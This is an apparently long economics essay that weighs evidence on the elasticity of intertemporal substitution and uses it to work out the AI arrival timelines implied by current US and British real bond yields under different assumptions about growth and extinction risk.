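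Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, estimate how the probability that a result gets published depends on the result itself, using either replications of published studies or the pattern of results in a meta-analysis. One can then use that probability to correct each estimate separately. Suppose insignificant results are a tenth as likely to be published as significant ones, and a paper reports an elasticity of 0.42 with a standard error of 0.2. If the true elasticity were 0.18, half of the published estimates would be above 0.42 and half below, so the corrected value is 0.18. A reported 0.8 with the same standard error would barely change, because this kind of selection has the largest effect on results that only just reached significance.

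All of these methods take the reported standard error as given. Irsova, Bom, Havranek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research* that researchers partly choose it. A researcher analyzing households over several years has to decide whether to treat errors as related within a household, a region or a year, and each choice gives a different standard error. If researchers with small estimates pick the one that makes their results significant, the simple average stays correct and the correction introduces a bias. In their simulations, the simple average sometimes did better than the corrections even when this kind of selection was only a third as common as selection on the estimates.

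Their remedy uses only the part of the reported variance that sample size can explain, because researchers can change a variance formula more easily than they can collect more data. They tested it on several hundred meta-analyses, mostly in economics. In the 239 where sample size predicted the variance very well, the new estimate was closer to zero than the PET-PEESE estimate 71% of the time. So overstated precision has usually left corrected estimates too far from zero, which doesn't support the view that the correction went too far.

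Havranek tried a similar correction in 2013, using the number of observations as an instrument for the standard error. The slope fell to 1.7 and the corrected mean was 0.03, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.10. That check still weighted estimates by their reported precision, which the newer method does not. Sample size may also be a poor guide to precision in national data. Going from quarterly to monthly figures triples the number of observations but adds little information about how people respond to interest rates over several years. The data and code are public, so anyone can rerun the correction with the newer methods.

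Havranek checked for selection in the paper's results with a funnel plot of its 14 estimates of β. The plot was symmetrical around two, but all 14 estimates come from the same data, so the test had little chance of detecting selection.

### What no correction for selection can fix

A perfect correction for publication bias would recover the average of all the estimates economists made, published or not. That average would still contain any error that their methods share, as Havranek acknowledges. Most studies run Hall's regression, and if changes in patience make its slope low even when the elasticity is high, averaging 169 studies would not remove the error. A corrected mean of zero for national data is therefore good evidence that the slope is close to zero, but whether the elasticity is also close to zero depends on why interest rates moved.

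Evidence from other research designs is therefore more useful than more regressions of the same kind. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) estimates an elasticity of about 0.1 by fitting models of household saving to the way consumption responds to economic shocks. A higher value would make consumption in the models rise too much when interest rates fall. One weakness is that households' inflation expectations may react more strongly to oil shocks than professional forecasters' expectations do. Still, the estimate agrees with the British mortgage study, which uses completely different data.

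### Why many economists still use 1 to 2

The papers that Havranek lists use values from 0.2 to 2, and many others use 1 because it makes the algebra simple. Researchers who choose high values have reasons that the correction doesn't address.

Robert Barro, who used an elasticity of 2 in a 2009 paper on rare economic disasters, argued that national estimates have too many faults and that Gruber's evidence from taxes was better. This is a fair reason to ignore the corrected mean of zero but a weaker reason to choose 2, since Gruber could not rule out 0.75.

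Guvenen suggested how both sides could be right. If a small, flexible group owns most of the wealth, it can drive investment while everyone else accounts for most consumption, so national consumption barely responds to interest rates. A model of investment then needs a high elasticity. The argument is weaker for bond yields, because each group's influence on them depends on its spending rather than its wealth.

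The long-run-risk modelers' arguments from share prices and changing uncertainty don't depend on which estimates get published either. But Havranek points out that if better methods were gradually removing a downward bias, one might expect reported estimates to rise with the year of publication, and they have not.

### A working range

| Kind of evidence | Elasticity | Main reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
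| National data, corrected | 0 to 0.1 | Changes in patience can hide the response |
| Household Euler equations, corrected | about 0.2 | Many of the households own no bonds |
| Asset holders, corrected | 0.3 to 0.4 | Few estimates, and a correction that may be too strong |
| British mortgage borrowers | 0.1 | Some borrowers ignore the thresholds |
| American survey of spending plans | 0.5 | Errors in expected inflation |
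| Older Americans with 401(k) plans | 0.74 | Many never change their contributions |
| Norwegian business owners | 1.6 | Hidden savings would look the same |
| American tax rates | 2 | Very imprecise |
| Models of share prices | 1.5 to 2 | Modelers choose the value to fit prices |

A range of 0.1 to 2 covers nearly all of this evidence. Values below 0.1 would require an implausible rate of time preference to match actual interest rates, and only the evidence on the richest Danes suggests a value above 2.

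Weighting every value in the range equally would put more than half of the weight above 1, where the evidence is thinnest. A reasonable split is a quarter of the weight on 0.1 to 0.3, half on 0.3 to 1 and a quarter on 1 to 2. The most careful study and the corrected national data both support the bottom part, but the study concerns mortgage borrowers and the national data may reflect changes in patience. The middle part contains most of the estimates for people who actually hold financial assets. It would naturally start at 0.5 without the correction, but the corrected mean for asset holders justifies starting at 0.3. The top part gets as much as a quarter because wealthy, flexible households have a growing influence on yields at long maturities.

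These weights should be used to average the premiums, not the elasticities, because the premium falls steeply at low elasticities and slowly at high ones. If elasticities of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5 represent the three parts, the premiums for moderate acceleration are 2.27, 1.28 and 0.61 points, and their weighted average is 1.36 points. Putting the average elasticity of 0.73 into the formula gives only 1.11 points.

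## Estimating directly how rates respond to growth

The elasticity ψ enters the AI calculation only through k, which is the change in growth multiplied by 1/ψ. One can therefore estimate this multiplier directly, without first estimating ψ, from how much higher real rates were when people expected growth to be a percentage point higher. Chow and colleagues found an average slope of 0.53 in the November 2023 version of their paper. Under the Ramsey rule, that implies an elasticity of about 1.9, roughly five times Havranek's corrected figure of 0.36 for asset holders.

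### Growth forecasts and real rates in 89 countries

The regression has the interest rate on the left:

r = constant + β · expected growth + error

If savers have constant-elasticity utility, and whatever changes growth expectations affects rates only through those expectations, β equals 1/ψ. This regression has the same form as the reversed regression that gave erratic results for Yogo's eleven countries. But it has forecast growth on the right-hand side instead of actual growth, so the surprises that made those estimates unreliable drop out.

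The forecasts come from Consensus Economics, a firm that polls professional forecasters about growth and inflation over the next ten years. It ran these long-range polls twice a year before 2014 and has run them quarterly since. Chow and colleagues measured the ten-year real rate with inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries and, in a much larger sample from 89 countries, with ordinary bond yields minus forecast inflation. They subtracted an allowance for the risk of government default. They also dropped cases where the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between two polls, or the real rate by more than three.

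They ran the regression on both levels and changes. They trust the regression on changes more because a constant error in a country's measured rate cancels out. The table gives the slopes.

| | Inflation-linked, GDP | Inflation-linked, consumption | Ordinary bonds, GDP | Ordinary bonds, consumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change between polls | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
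| Change over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Change over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The average of 0.53 covers the twelve regressions on changes, and the average for inflation-linked bonds alone is 0.56. Every slope is positive, and all but one are significant at the 5% level. Individually, the sixteen slopes imply elasticities from 1 to more than 5.

These results are correlations. Chow and colleagues planned to add causal evidence from patent announcements, which raise growth expectations for reasons unrelated to interest rates, but that work was unfinished in 2023. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version still finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and realized growth across countries.

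### Why the slope and the household estimates disagree

Errors in the forecasts flatten the estimated slope. Professional forecasters are not the people who buy the bonds, and their ten-year growth forecasts barely move between polls, so much of the measured movement may be noise. If the true elasticity were 0.36, the true slope would be 2.8, and noise would have to make up 81% of the variance in the forecasts to bring the estimate down to 0.53.

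Noise that lasts for only one poll should matter less over longer periods, because real changes accumulate and the noise doesn't. In the ordinary-bond sample, the slope for GDP rises from 0.42 between polls to 0.89 over five years, and the slope for consumption rises from 0.23 to 0.82. If temporary noise fully explained the lower slopes over short periods, the true slope would be about 1. But the two-year slopes are too low for that explanation, and the slopes for inflation-linked bonds don't rise steadily.

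Open capital markets would also flatten the slope, and this matters more for AI. When forecasters become more optimistic about Portugal alone, foreign lenders can meet the extra demand for loans, so Portuguese rates need not move much. Only growth that many countries share has to raise rates everywhere. Suppose ψ is 0.36, so that 1/ψ is about 2.8, and rates respond only to the shared part of growth, which makes up 19% of the variance in the forecasts. The regression slope would then be 2.8 × 0.19, or 0.53. But transformative AI would presumably speed up growth in most of the world at once, so the right multiplier would be 2.8. One could test this explanation by averaging growth forecasts and rates across countries before running the regression, but that leaves a single series about thirty years long.

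The adjustment for default risk may bias the estimated slope in the other direction. Chow and colleagues write that they subtract the yearly probability of default, which they compute by assuming that bondholders recover 60% of their money. But a lender who expects to lose 40% in a default needs compensation for only 40% of that probability. If insurance against default costs one point a year, the default probability is about 2.5%, and subtracting all of it removes 1.5 points too many. In a debt crisis, default risk rises as growth forecasts fall, so the excess subtraction lowers the measured rate at the same time and creates a positive slope even if rates don't respond to growth. This should matter little for Germany and a good deal for Brazil or Italy. Chow and colleagues report that subtracting the insurance cost instead still gives significant slopes with the same sign.

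Shifts in patience can make household estimates of ψ too low. They do not bias the slope of rates on growth, as long as patience and growth expectations move independently. Errors flatten both the household slope, which is ψ, and the cross-country slope, which is 1/ψ, so they lower the household estimate of ψ and raise the cross-country one. An elasticity near 1 reconciles the two with the fewest ad hoc assumptions. It would mean that noise and local growth have cut the cross-country slope by about half, and that the household estimates are too low by a factor of nearly three.

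### Most changes in real rates have other causes

Expected growth explains between 1% and 10% of the variance in the regressions on changes. This low explanatory power matters a great deal when inferring AI timelines from bond yields, because that requires reasoning from rates back to growth.

The fit is best for five-year changes in inflation-linked yields and expected consumption growth, where regressing yields on growth gives a slope of 0.63. In a regression with one explanatory variable, the slope in the opposite direction is the share of variance explained divided by the original slope, or 0.10/0.63 = 0.16. A one-point rise in the real rate has therefore gone with an increase of about a sixth of a point in expected growth. Inverting the original slope would give 1.6 points, but that would be right only if nothing but growth moved rates.

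Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", study the natural rate, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have faded. By many estimates, it has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. They added up its movements in the three days around news about deficits, AI and Federal Reserve meetings. Fiscal news accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and news about AI and Fed meetings accounted for none of it, so they call the rise a puzzle.

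The earlier decline was larger and had many causes. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, attributes a fall of about five percentage points in advanced economies' natural rate to changes in the demand for capital and especially its supply. Central banks may also have caused some of the long swings. In Nagel's *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences* (2026), people base their inflation expectations on the inflation they have lived through, and central banks hold real rates high or low for years to bring those expectations back to target. Long-term real rates then move about as much as short-term ones, even if growth prospects don't change.

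The constant in the level regressions is about −2%. Under the Ramsey rule it would equal the rate of time preference, but a negative value need not mean that people prefer the future to the present. Chow and colleagues discuss models in which households save as a precaution because they can't insure against losing their jobs. In the simplest of these models, the line relating interest rates to growth shifts down while its slope stays at 1/ψ.

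### The longer record

Most studies that go back further than the 1990s find a weak link between growth and real rates, or none. Stephen Miran, a former White House adviser, has argued that today's high real rates reflect rapid growth to come. The economist Menzie Chinn responds in Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026). He accepts that the link is clear in a simple textbook model, but reproduces a graph suggesting that it may not hold in the data. The graph comes from a 2016 study by Hamilton, Harris, Hatzius and West, which used policy rates and short-term bill rates.

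Lunsford and West (2019) studied safe US rates, mostly from 1890 to 2016, and found that real rates were, if anything, lower when productivity grew faster. Borio and three coauthors studied a century and a half of data and found that the usual explanations for real rates, including growth, fail over the full period even where they seem to work in recent decades. The results are roughly the same in a wider group of 17 countries (Borio, Disyatat and colleagues, *Online Appendix to “Why So Low for So Long?”*, 2022).

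In *Longrun Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates*, Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing study seven centuries of long-term real rates in the advanced economies. They find that rates have fallen along a steady trend since the Renaissance, with lasting breaks only at the Black Death and a wave of government defaults in 1557. They find no relationship between real rates and either output growth or population growth.

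Chow and colleagues object to how these studies measure expected inflation. Inflation-linked bonds and long-range surveys are recent, so for earlier periods researchers have to estimate expected inflation from past inflation, usually by assuming that a fixed fraction of this year's inflation carries into next year. Because the real rate is the dependent variable in the regression, random errors in these forecasts would only make the estimates less precise, but errors correlated with growth can reverse the sign of the estimated effect of growth on rates.

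Suppose prices have been stable for years and a depression then cuts them by 6%. The rule assumes that half of the latest change will continue, so it predicts a further fall of 3%, while lenders expect prices to level off. Bonds yield 4%, down from 6% before the depression. The true real rate has fallen by two points, along with growth prospects, but the measured one has risen from 6% to 7%. For this reason, a sample that includes the 1930s could easily show a negative link between growth and real rates.

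The objection that a backward-looking rule mismeasures expected inflation is a good reply to studies of yearly data, and the objection that central banks control short-term rates is a good reply to Hamilton and coauthors. Neither works well against Rogoff and colleagues, who used long-term rates. Over several decades a backward-looking rule gets average inflation about right, so its errors can't produce a decline in real rates that lasts for centuries.

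Chow and colleagues' better answer to that decline is that governments became safer borrowers. In Schmelzing's data, real rates jump during the Napoleonic Wars, when lenders had reason to worry about being repaid. People may also have become more patient over the centuries. Default risk may matter even for modern yields. Miller, Paron and Wachter (2025), in *Sovereign default and the decline in interest rates*, attribute the fall in government yields over the past half-century to lower inflation and default risk.

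The long record still helps show how large the slope is. Before the industrial revolution, output per head in the leading economies grew by a small fraction of a percent a year, and afterwards by one to two percent. If growth rose by 1.5 points, real rates should have risen by about four points with a slope of 2.8, and by less than one point with a slope of 0.53. Governments also became safer borrowers, which could have masked a rise of less than one point much more easily than a rise of four. The comparison is loose, because the acceleration took generations and hardly anyone in 1780 expected it, but the evidence counts against the lowest elasticities.

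It also limits what one can conclude from the positive slopes. Nearly all the data behind them come from the past thirty years or so, when growth expectations and real rates were both drifting down in rich countries, and Borio and coauthors find that links from this period do not hold in longer samples. Regressions on changes remove a steady common drift, but Chow and colleagues' comparison of real rates with later growth does not. Their American series starts in 1999, so it has 14 yearly observations of ten-year growth but only two decades that don't overlap. They note that the pattern across four countries would predict growth of 2.6% a year from the American ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022, and 0.7% from the British rate of −0.2%. They warn against taking these figures seriously.

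### From half a point of growth to 28 points

Chow and colleagues excluded larger revisions and measured how rates respond when a growth forecast moves by half a percentage point or less from one poll to the next. Even over five years, forecasts of ten-year growth rarely move by more than a point or two, whereas explosive growth would be an increase of 28 points.

If the elasticity is constant, the Ramsey rule is a straight line, so it doesn't matter how far we extrapolate. In practice, extrapolating to very fast growth greatly magnifies small differences between regressions. The level regression for inflation-linked bonds predicts a real rate of 16% when GDP grows at 30% a year. The same regression on ordinary bonds predicts 3.7%, one percentage point above the US 30-year yield of March 2026.

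This problem is less serious than it looks, because in the bond formula the premium before arrival can't exceed the arrival rate. The next table shows the premium on a 30-year bond for a 3% arrival rate, with standard utility.

| Slope | Implied ψ | Growth rises from 2% to 5% | Growth rises from 2% to 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.19 | 5.3 | 0.19 | 1.33 |
| 0.53 | 1.9 | 0.49 | 2.27 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 2.62 |
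| 2.8 | 0.36 | 1.77 | 2.87 |

The fivefold disagreement about the slope, between 0.53 and 2.8, changes the premium by 0.6 points if growth is explosive. If growth accelerates only moderately, the premium differs by a factor of more than three. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a baseline. If they are right, the slope has to be extrapolated by only two or three points of growth, which is not far outside the data, but the premium then depends mainly on which estimate of the slope is correct.

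Growth from AI might also affect rates differently from the growth in the sample. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People soon tire of getting more of the same goods, while new kinds of goods can keep an extra dollar valuable. Chow and colleagues accept that this could leave rates unchanged, as could preferences that depend only on how one's consumption compares with other people's. The measured slope of 0.53 has an advantage over a mortgage-based elasticity here because past growth also brought new goods and richer neighbors, so the slope already includes their effect on rates. It would overstate the effect of AI if AI's growth consisted more of new goods than past growth did.

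The extrapolation could fail more badly if AI changes who receives the income. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to take over their work and the income from AI labor to go to whoever is wealthy when it arrives. Their race to accumulate wealth pushes one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16% before AI arrives. In a later paper by Maresca, quoted by the financial news site Blockworks, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. The slope is negative there because the gains from AI bypass the people who buy safe bonds. Thirty years of small forecast revisions can't show which of these models is closer to the truth, because forecasters never expected machines to replace most human labor during those years.

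## Computing the implied timeline for each value of the elasticity

Computing a date from an elasticity also requires today's long-term real yield and the part of that yield due to AI. Anyone can look up the yield, but the AI part can't be observed, so an analyst has to assume a value for it and see how the date changes as that value varies.

### Current real yields

The 10-year US real yield was 2.95% on December 3, 2026 (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). The 30-year yield was about the same on September 24 (Kotok 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*). The 30-year yield may be a little higher now, because the 10-year yield jumped from 2.63% to 2.92% between November 6 and 16 (EconoTimes 2026, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*).

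Most of this year's rise in the 30-year real yield came after April. The St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* shows a monthly average of 2.58% in December 2025 and 2.66% in April 2026. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2026) lists a yield of 2.473% for a February sale of 30-year inflation-linked bonds. An August auction yielded 2.973%, the highest at such an auction in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

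British yields are higher before adjusting for inflation. On September 1 the 10-year gilt (a British government bond) closed at 5.21% and the 30-year gilt at 5.85%, according to Xinhua's *UK 30-year government bond yield hits highest level since 1998* (2026). If investors expect inflation of 2%, the Bank of England's target, the real yields are about 3.2% and 3.9%. If they expect 3%, the real yields are about 2.2% and 2.9%. Even the lower pair is well above the −2.4% real yield at which Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in 2021.

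Few of the usual explanations for the rise involve AI. Market analysts told Xinhua that tension in the Middle East had raised energy prices and that investors were worried about government debt. Tipswatch also attributes most of this year's rise in American real yields to an inflation shock. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, finds that most of the rise in 10-year American yields since late February is in real yields. Inflation could raise real yields as well as nominal ones if investors expect the Federal Reserve to fight it with high interest rates.

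### Term premiums, liquidity premiums and r*

A long-term real yield has three parts. The largest is usually the average short-term real rate investors expect over the bond's life. The term premium compensates them for the risk that rates will rise and push the bond's price below what they paid. The liquidity premium compensates them for the difficulty of selling inflation-linked bonds, which trade less than ordinary ones. A 2.95% yield might, for example, consist of an expected rate of 1.9%, a term premium of 0.8 points and a liquidity premium of 0.25 points.

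The two premiums change over time, and an analyst who mistakes a higher term premium for an AI premium will infer a timeline that is too short. If the premiums were constant, the analyst could treat them as part of the yield in a world without AI.

Christensen and Rudebusch try to remove these premiums. They use four statistical models of bond yields to estimate r*, the natural rate, as the average short-term real rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead. All four models adjust for the term premium, and two also adjust for liquidity. Their estimates of the level of r* differ by about a percentage point, which shows how hard it is to separate the components of yields. The models agree much better on the change, with each showing a rise of about one point from a low in 2020 or 2021 to 2025. Surveys of professional forecasters and the Federal Reserve's long-run projections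 show a similar upturn.

The 30-year real yield has risen by about three percentage points since March 2022, when it was below zero. Much of that rise probably reflects term premiums and the interest rates investors expect over the next few years.

One percentage point is therefore a natural figure for illustrating the calculation, since it attributes the whole rise in r* to AI. This is a generous assumption, because most of the rise took place between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. The four estimates of r* even fell, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, around the 26 AI model releases that Christensen and Rudebusch studied.

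### The risk-free rate puzzle

At ψ = 0.1, the Ramsey rule gives a yield of 21%, about seven times the actual rate. This is Weil's risk-free rate puzzle. People who dislike uneven spending this much should not be willing to lend to the government for 30 years at less than 3%.

One way to match the yield is to choose ρ so that the equation balances. The table shows the ρ required if none of the 2.95% is due to AI, and if one percentage point is. The last column shows how much a person with the first of these values of ρ would care about wellbeing 30 years from now, relative to the same wellbeing today.

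| Elasticity ψ | ρ if no part of the yield is due to AI | ρ if one point is due to AI | Weight on wellbeing in 30 years (no AI part) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −17.05% | −18.05% | 167 |
| 0.3 | −3.72% | −4.72% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | −1.05% | −2.05% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.95% | −0.05% | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.62% | 0.62% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.95% | 0.95% | 0.56 |

At ψ = 0.1, explaining low rates by patience alone would require people to care 167 times as much about being well off in 2056 as about being well off now, and nobody does. Something else must be holding rates down, and ordinary fluctuations in national consumption are too small to do it.

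Rare disasters are better at closing the gap. Suppose that each year there is a small chance p that consumption falls by 30%, and that government bonds still pay in full if it does. An extra dollar is worth 0.7^(−1/ψ) times as much after the fall as before it, which lowers the real rate by p · (0.7^(−1/ψ) − 1). At ψ = 0.1, a dollar becomes 35 times as valuable, so a chance of only 0.52% a year, or one disaster in about 190 years, lowers the rate from 21% to 2.95%. At ψ = 0.5, a dollar becomes only twice as valuable, and closing the much smaller gap takes a 2% chance, or one disaster every 50 years.

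So a very low elasticity is possible if people fear a rare event. The uninsured risk of losing a job could lower the real interest rate in a similar way.

### Resetting the baseline for each elasticity

For an inferred timeline, it matters little which of these forces explains the low level of rates, provided AI would not change it. The yield is the sum of two terms:

yield = baseline + AI yield premium

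The baseline is the yield in a world where AI never comes. It includes ρ, g0/ψ, the effects of precautionary saving and fear of disasters, and the ordinary term and liquidity premiums. The AI yield premium depends only on h, the yearly chance of AI's arrival, and k, the number of percentage points by which the Ramsey rate rises after arrival. If the analyst adjusts the baseline for each elasticity so that the total always equals today's yield, they can no longer infer anything about AI from the level of the yield, only from the assumed premium.

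Skipping this step gives strange answers. Suppose an analyst leaves ρ at 1%, ignores the other forces and attributes whatever is left of the 2.95% to AI. When ψ is 1 or less, the baseline is at least 3%, so nothing is left for AI and no arrival date fits. At ψ = 1.5, the remainder is 0.62 points, which implies a median wait of 23 years if AI moderately accelerates growth from 2% to 5%. At ψ = 2, the remainder is 0.95 points and the median wait is 8 years. These results would seem to show that AI is either near or impossible to reconcile with bond prices, but they come almost entirely from the risk-free rate puzzle.

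The size of the reset is also uncertain. If AI ended the risk of disasters, rates would rise further after its arrival. At ψ = 0.5, this would add about two points to the six that come from faster growth, and the same one-point premium would imply a median wait of 41 years instead of 35. If AI instead made disasters short of extinction more likely, rates would rise by less after its arrival, and the implied wait would be shorter.

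### When investors know the arrival date

The simplest inversion assumes that everyone knows AI will arrive in year s, before the bond matures in year T. Growth then runs at its old rate for s years and at its new rate for T − s years. The Ramsey rate is higher by k in those later years only, so the premium a is the average over the bond's life:

a = k · (T − s)/T

Solving for the arrival date gives s = T · (1 − a/k). With a 30-year bond (T = 30), a one-point premium (a = 1), ψ = 1 and growth rising to 5%, k is 3 points and the implied date is 30 × (1 − 1/3), or year 20. At ψ = 2, k is 1.5 points and the implied date is year 10. At ψ = 0.1, k is 30 points and the implied date is year 29.

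With explosive growth of 30% a year, the implied arrival time is always close to 30 years, at 29.9 years for ψ = 0.1, 28.9 for ψ = 1 and 27.9 for ψ = 2. At ψ = 1, one year of explosive growth adds 28 points to that year's rate, or nearly one point a year when spread over 30 years. The arrival date must therefore fall about a year before the bond matures. The result mostly reflects the bond's maturity, since a 20-year bond with the same premium would put the arrival at year 19. Treating the date as known is therefore useful for checking arithmetic, but it provides little information about when investors expect explosive growth.

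### When investors know only the odds

With a constant yearly chance of arrival, the ratio of the bond's price to its price in a world without AI is the one derived earlier from the Euler equation:

Q = [k·e^(−hT) − h·e^(−kT)] / (k − h)

and the premium is −ln(Q)/T. There is no neat formula for h, but it is easy to find by trial. Here is the row for ψ = 0.3 with moderate acceleration.

1. Growth rises by three points, so k = 3/0.3 = 10 points, or 0.10. Over 30 years, e^(−kT) is e^(−3), or 0.050.
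2. A premium of one point over 30 years means that Q must be e^(−0.3), or 0.741.
3. Try h = 1%. Then e^(−hT) is 0.741 and Q is (0.1 × 0.741 − 0.01 × 0.050)/0.09, or 0.818. The premium is 0.67 points, which is too low.
4. Try h = 2%. Then e^(−hT) is 0.549, Q is 0.674 and the premium is 1.32 points, which is too high.
5. Try h = 1.5%. Q is 0.741, as required.
6. The median wait is 0.69/0.015, or 46 years.

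The table gives the median wait in years for each elasticity, under standard utility, when AI accounts for one percentage point of the 30-year yield.

| Elasticity ψ | Growth rises to 30% | Growth rises to 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 68 | 61 |
| 0.3 | 67 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 35 |
| 1 | 61 | 19 |
| 1.5 | 57 | 12 |
| 2 | 52 | 7 |

If growth is explosive, a twentyfold difference in ψ moves the median from the 2090s to the late 2070s, which is unlikely to change anyone's plans. If growth accelerates moderately, the same difference moves the median from the late 2080s to about 2033.

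A low elasticity implies a long wait for AI because growth then has a large effect on interest rates, so a small yearly chance of AI is enough to explain a given rise in yields. At ψ = 0.1, AI would make the bond's payment nearly worthless to its owner within a few years of arriving, so a 1.1% yearly chance adds one point to the yield. At ψ = 2, growth of 5% reduces the value of the payment so slowly that adding one point requires a 10% yearly chance.

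Under standard utility, the premium can't exceed the yearly chance of arrival, so a one-point premium requires a chance of at least 1% a year. The implied median is therefore at most 69 years (0.69 divided by 1%) at any elasticity, and both columns approach this limit at the top of the table. The premium also can't exceed k, the amount that acceleration adds to the Ramsey rate, so if the elasticity is high enough, no arrival date can account for the premium. At ψ = 3, moderate acceleration adds only one point, so even AI arriving tomorrow would barely account for it.

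Since ψ enters only through k, the right-hand column also covers other assumptions about growth. A 1.5-point rise in growth with ψ = 1 gives the same k, and so the same seven-year wait, as a three-point rise with ψ = 2. This matters because the Ramsey rule uses consumption growth, which may lag behind output growth. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, quotes Cristina Arellano, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, as saying that technology accounts for about 15% of American output but only 7% of consumption. If output grew at 5% after AI's arrival while companies kept investing much of the gain in data centers, consumption might grow at only 3.5%. With ψ = 1, an analyst who used 5% would infer a wait of 19 years instead of the correct 7.

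### When AI would cause extinction

If AI's arrival is certain to cause extinction, the premium equals h, the yearly chance of arrival. A premium of one percentage point then implies a 1% yearly chance and a median wait of 69 years, whether ψ is 0.1 or 2.

Mixed beliefs give results in between. Suppose investors think that 15% of arrivals would end in extinction and the rest in moderate acceleration. The one-point premium then implies a median wait of 15 years instead of 7 at ψ = 2, and 26 instead of 19 at ψ = 1. Each arrival now has a larger average effect on the bond's value, so a smaller chance of arrival explains the same premium. Even a modest fear of extinction therefore lengthens the implied timeline and makes it less sensitive to the elasticity. The longer timeline follows from holding the yield fixed, and it can be confusing because people who become more worried about extinction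 usually talk about AI with more urgency.

### If AI accounts for half a point, or for none of the yield

There are good reasons to attribute less than a full point to AI. Government deficits explain part of the rise in r*, and Christensen and Rudebusch cite a 2009 estimate by Thomas Laubach that each extra percentage point in the projected deficit-to-GDP ratio raises long-term real rates by about a quarter of a point. Sales by large investors also raise yields. Turko and Preston (2026), in *How elastic is the gilt market?*, estimate that selling 1% of all gilts raises the British 10-year yield by about 0.032 points. If the effect is proportional, selling 15% of them would add almost half a point even if expectations about AI stayed the same.

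Any rise in yields caused by borrowing to build data centers should not count toward the premium either. The five largest investors in data centers spent $200 billion in 2024, and forecasts for 2027 approach $1 trillion. Horwich reports that total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of American GDP since 2018, partly because housing investment has fallen, so the effect on yields seems small so far. Alisdair McKay, another Minneapolis Fed economist, doubts that many people connect a richer economy with being richer themselves. If McKay is right, they have no reason to save less, and the premium could be close to zero even if they expect AI to do remarkable things.

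With half a point due to AI, the median waits are as follows.

| Elasticity ψ | Growth rises to 30% | Growth rises to 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 137 | 123 |
| 0.3 | 134 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 72 |
| 1 | 122 | 43 |
| 1.5 | 114 | 29 |
| 2 | 105 | 21 |

For extinction, the median wait is 139 years. With explosive growth, halving the premium doubles the wait at every elasticity, so half a point of yield affects the wait much more than the full range of disputed values of ψ. With moderate acceleration, both matter a great deal, and halving the premium at ψ = 2 triples the wait from 7 years to 21. At the same elasticity, a premium of 1.25 points would imply a wait of about three years, and any premium above 1.5 points would have no solution.

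If none of the yield is due to AI, h is zero at every elasticity, and AI never arrives. A premium of exactly zero is hard to take literally, because an investor who gives AI any chance of raising consumption growth should demand some premium. A more useful case is a premium of 0.1 percentage points, which implies a median wait of about 690 years for explosive growth at ψ = 0.1 and about 130 years for moderate acceleration at ψ = 2.

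No value of h produces a negative premium in the model, which assumes standard utility and known growth after arrival. The model therefore could not reproduce the total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points in r* around model releases if that fall measured a change in beliefs about AI and investors had given AI little thought before. A negative premium requires a different assumption, such as greater uncertainty about future growth or a belief that the gains will go to other people.

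### Using the whole range of elasticities

A one-point premium and moderate acceleration imply median waits of 53, 30 and 12 years for elasticities of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5, which again represent the three parts of the working range. Averaging the waits is misleading, because a few very long ones can dominate the result. It is better to convert each wait into the chance that AI arrives within, say, 20 years, and to average those chances.

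| Elasticity ψ | Weight | Chance within 20 years, growth rises to 30% | Chance within 20 years, growth rises to 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 25% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 19% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 22% | 70% |
| Weighted average | | 20% | 41% |

The 20% follows reasonably firmly from the one-point assumption. The 41% averages answers that disagree, and an analyst might also want to change the weights after seeing those answers. At ψ = 1.5, a one-point premium implies that investors put the chance of arrival at 6% a year. An analyst who finds it implausible that bond investors believe this should conclude either that ψ is lower or that AI accounts for less than a point.

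These figures all assume standard utility, which ties risk aversion to 1/ψ. Setting risk aversion separately affects the explosive-growth timelines far more than changing ψ does, because very risk-averse investors hold bonds as insurance against AI failing to arrive. At ψ = 0.5, standard utility sets risk aversion at 2, and the median wait is 65 years. If risk aversion is instead 5 at the same ψ, the same one-point premium implies a 4% yearly chance of arrival and a median wait of 17 years. If it is 10, the chance is 9% and the median wait is 8 years.

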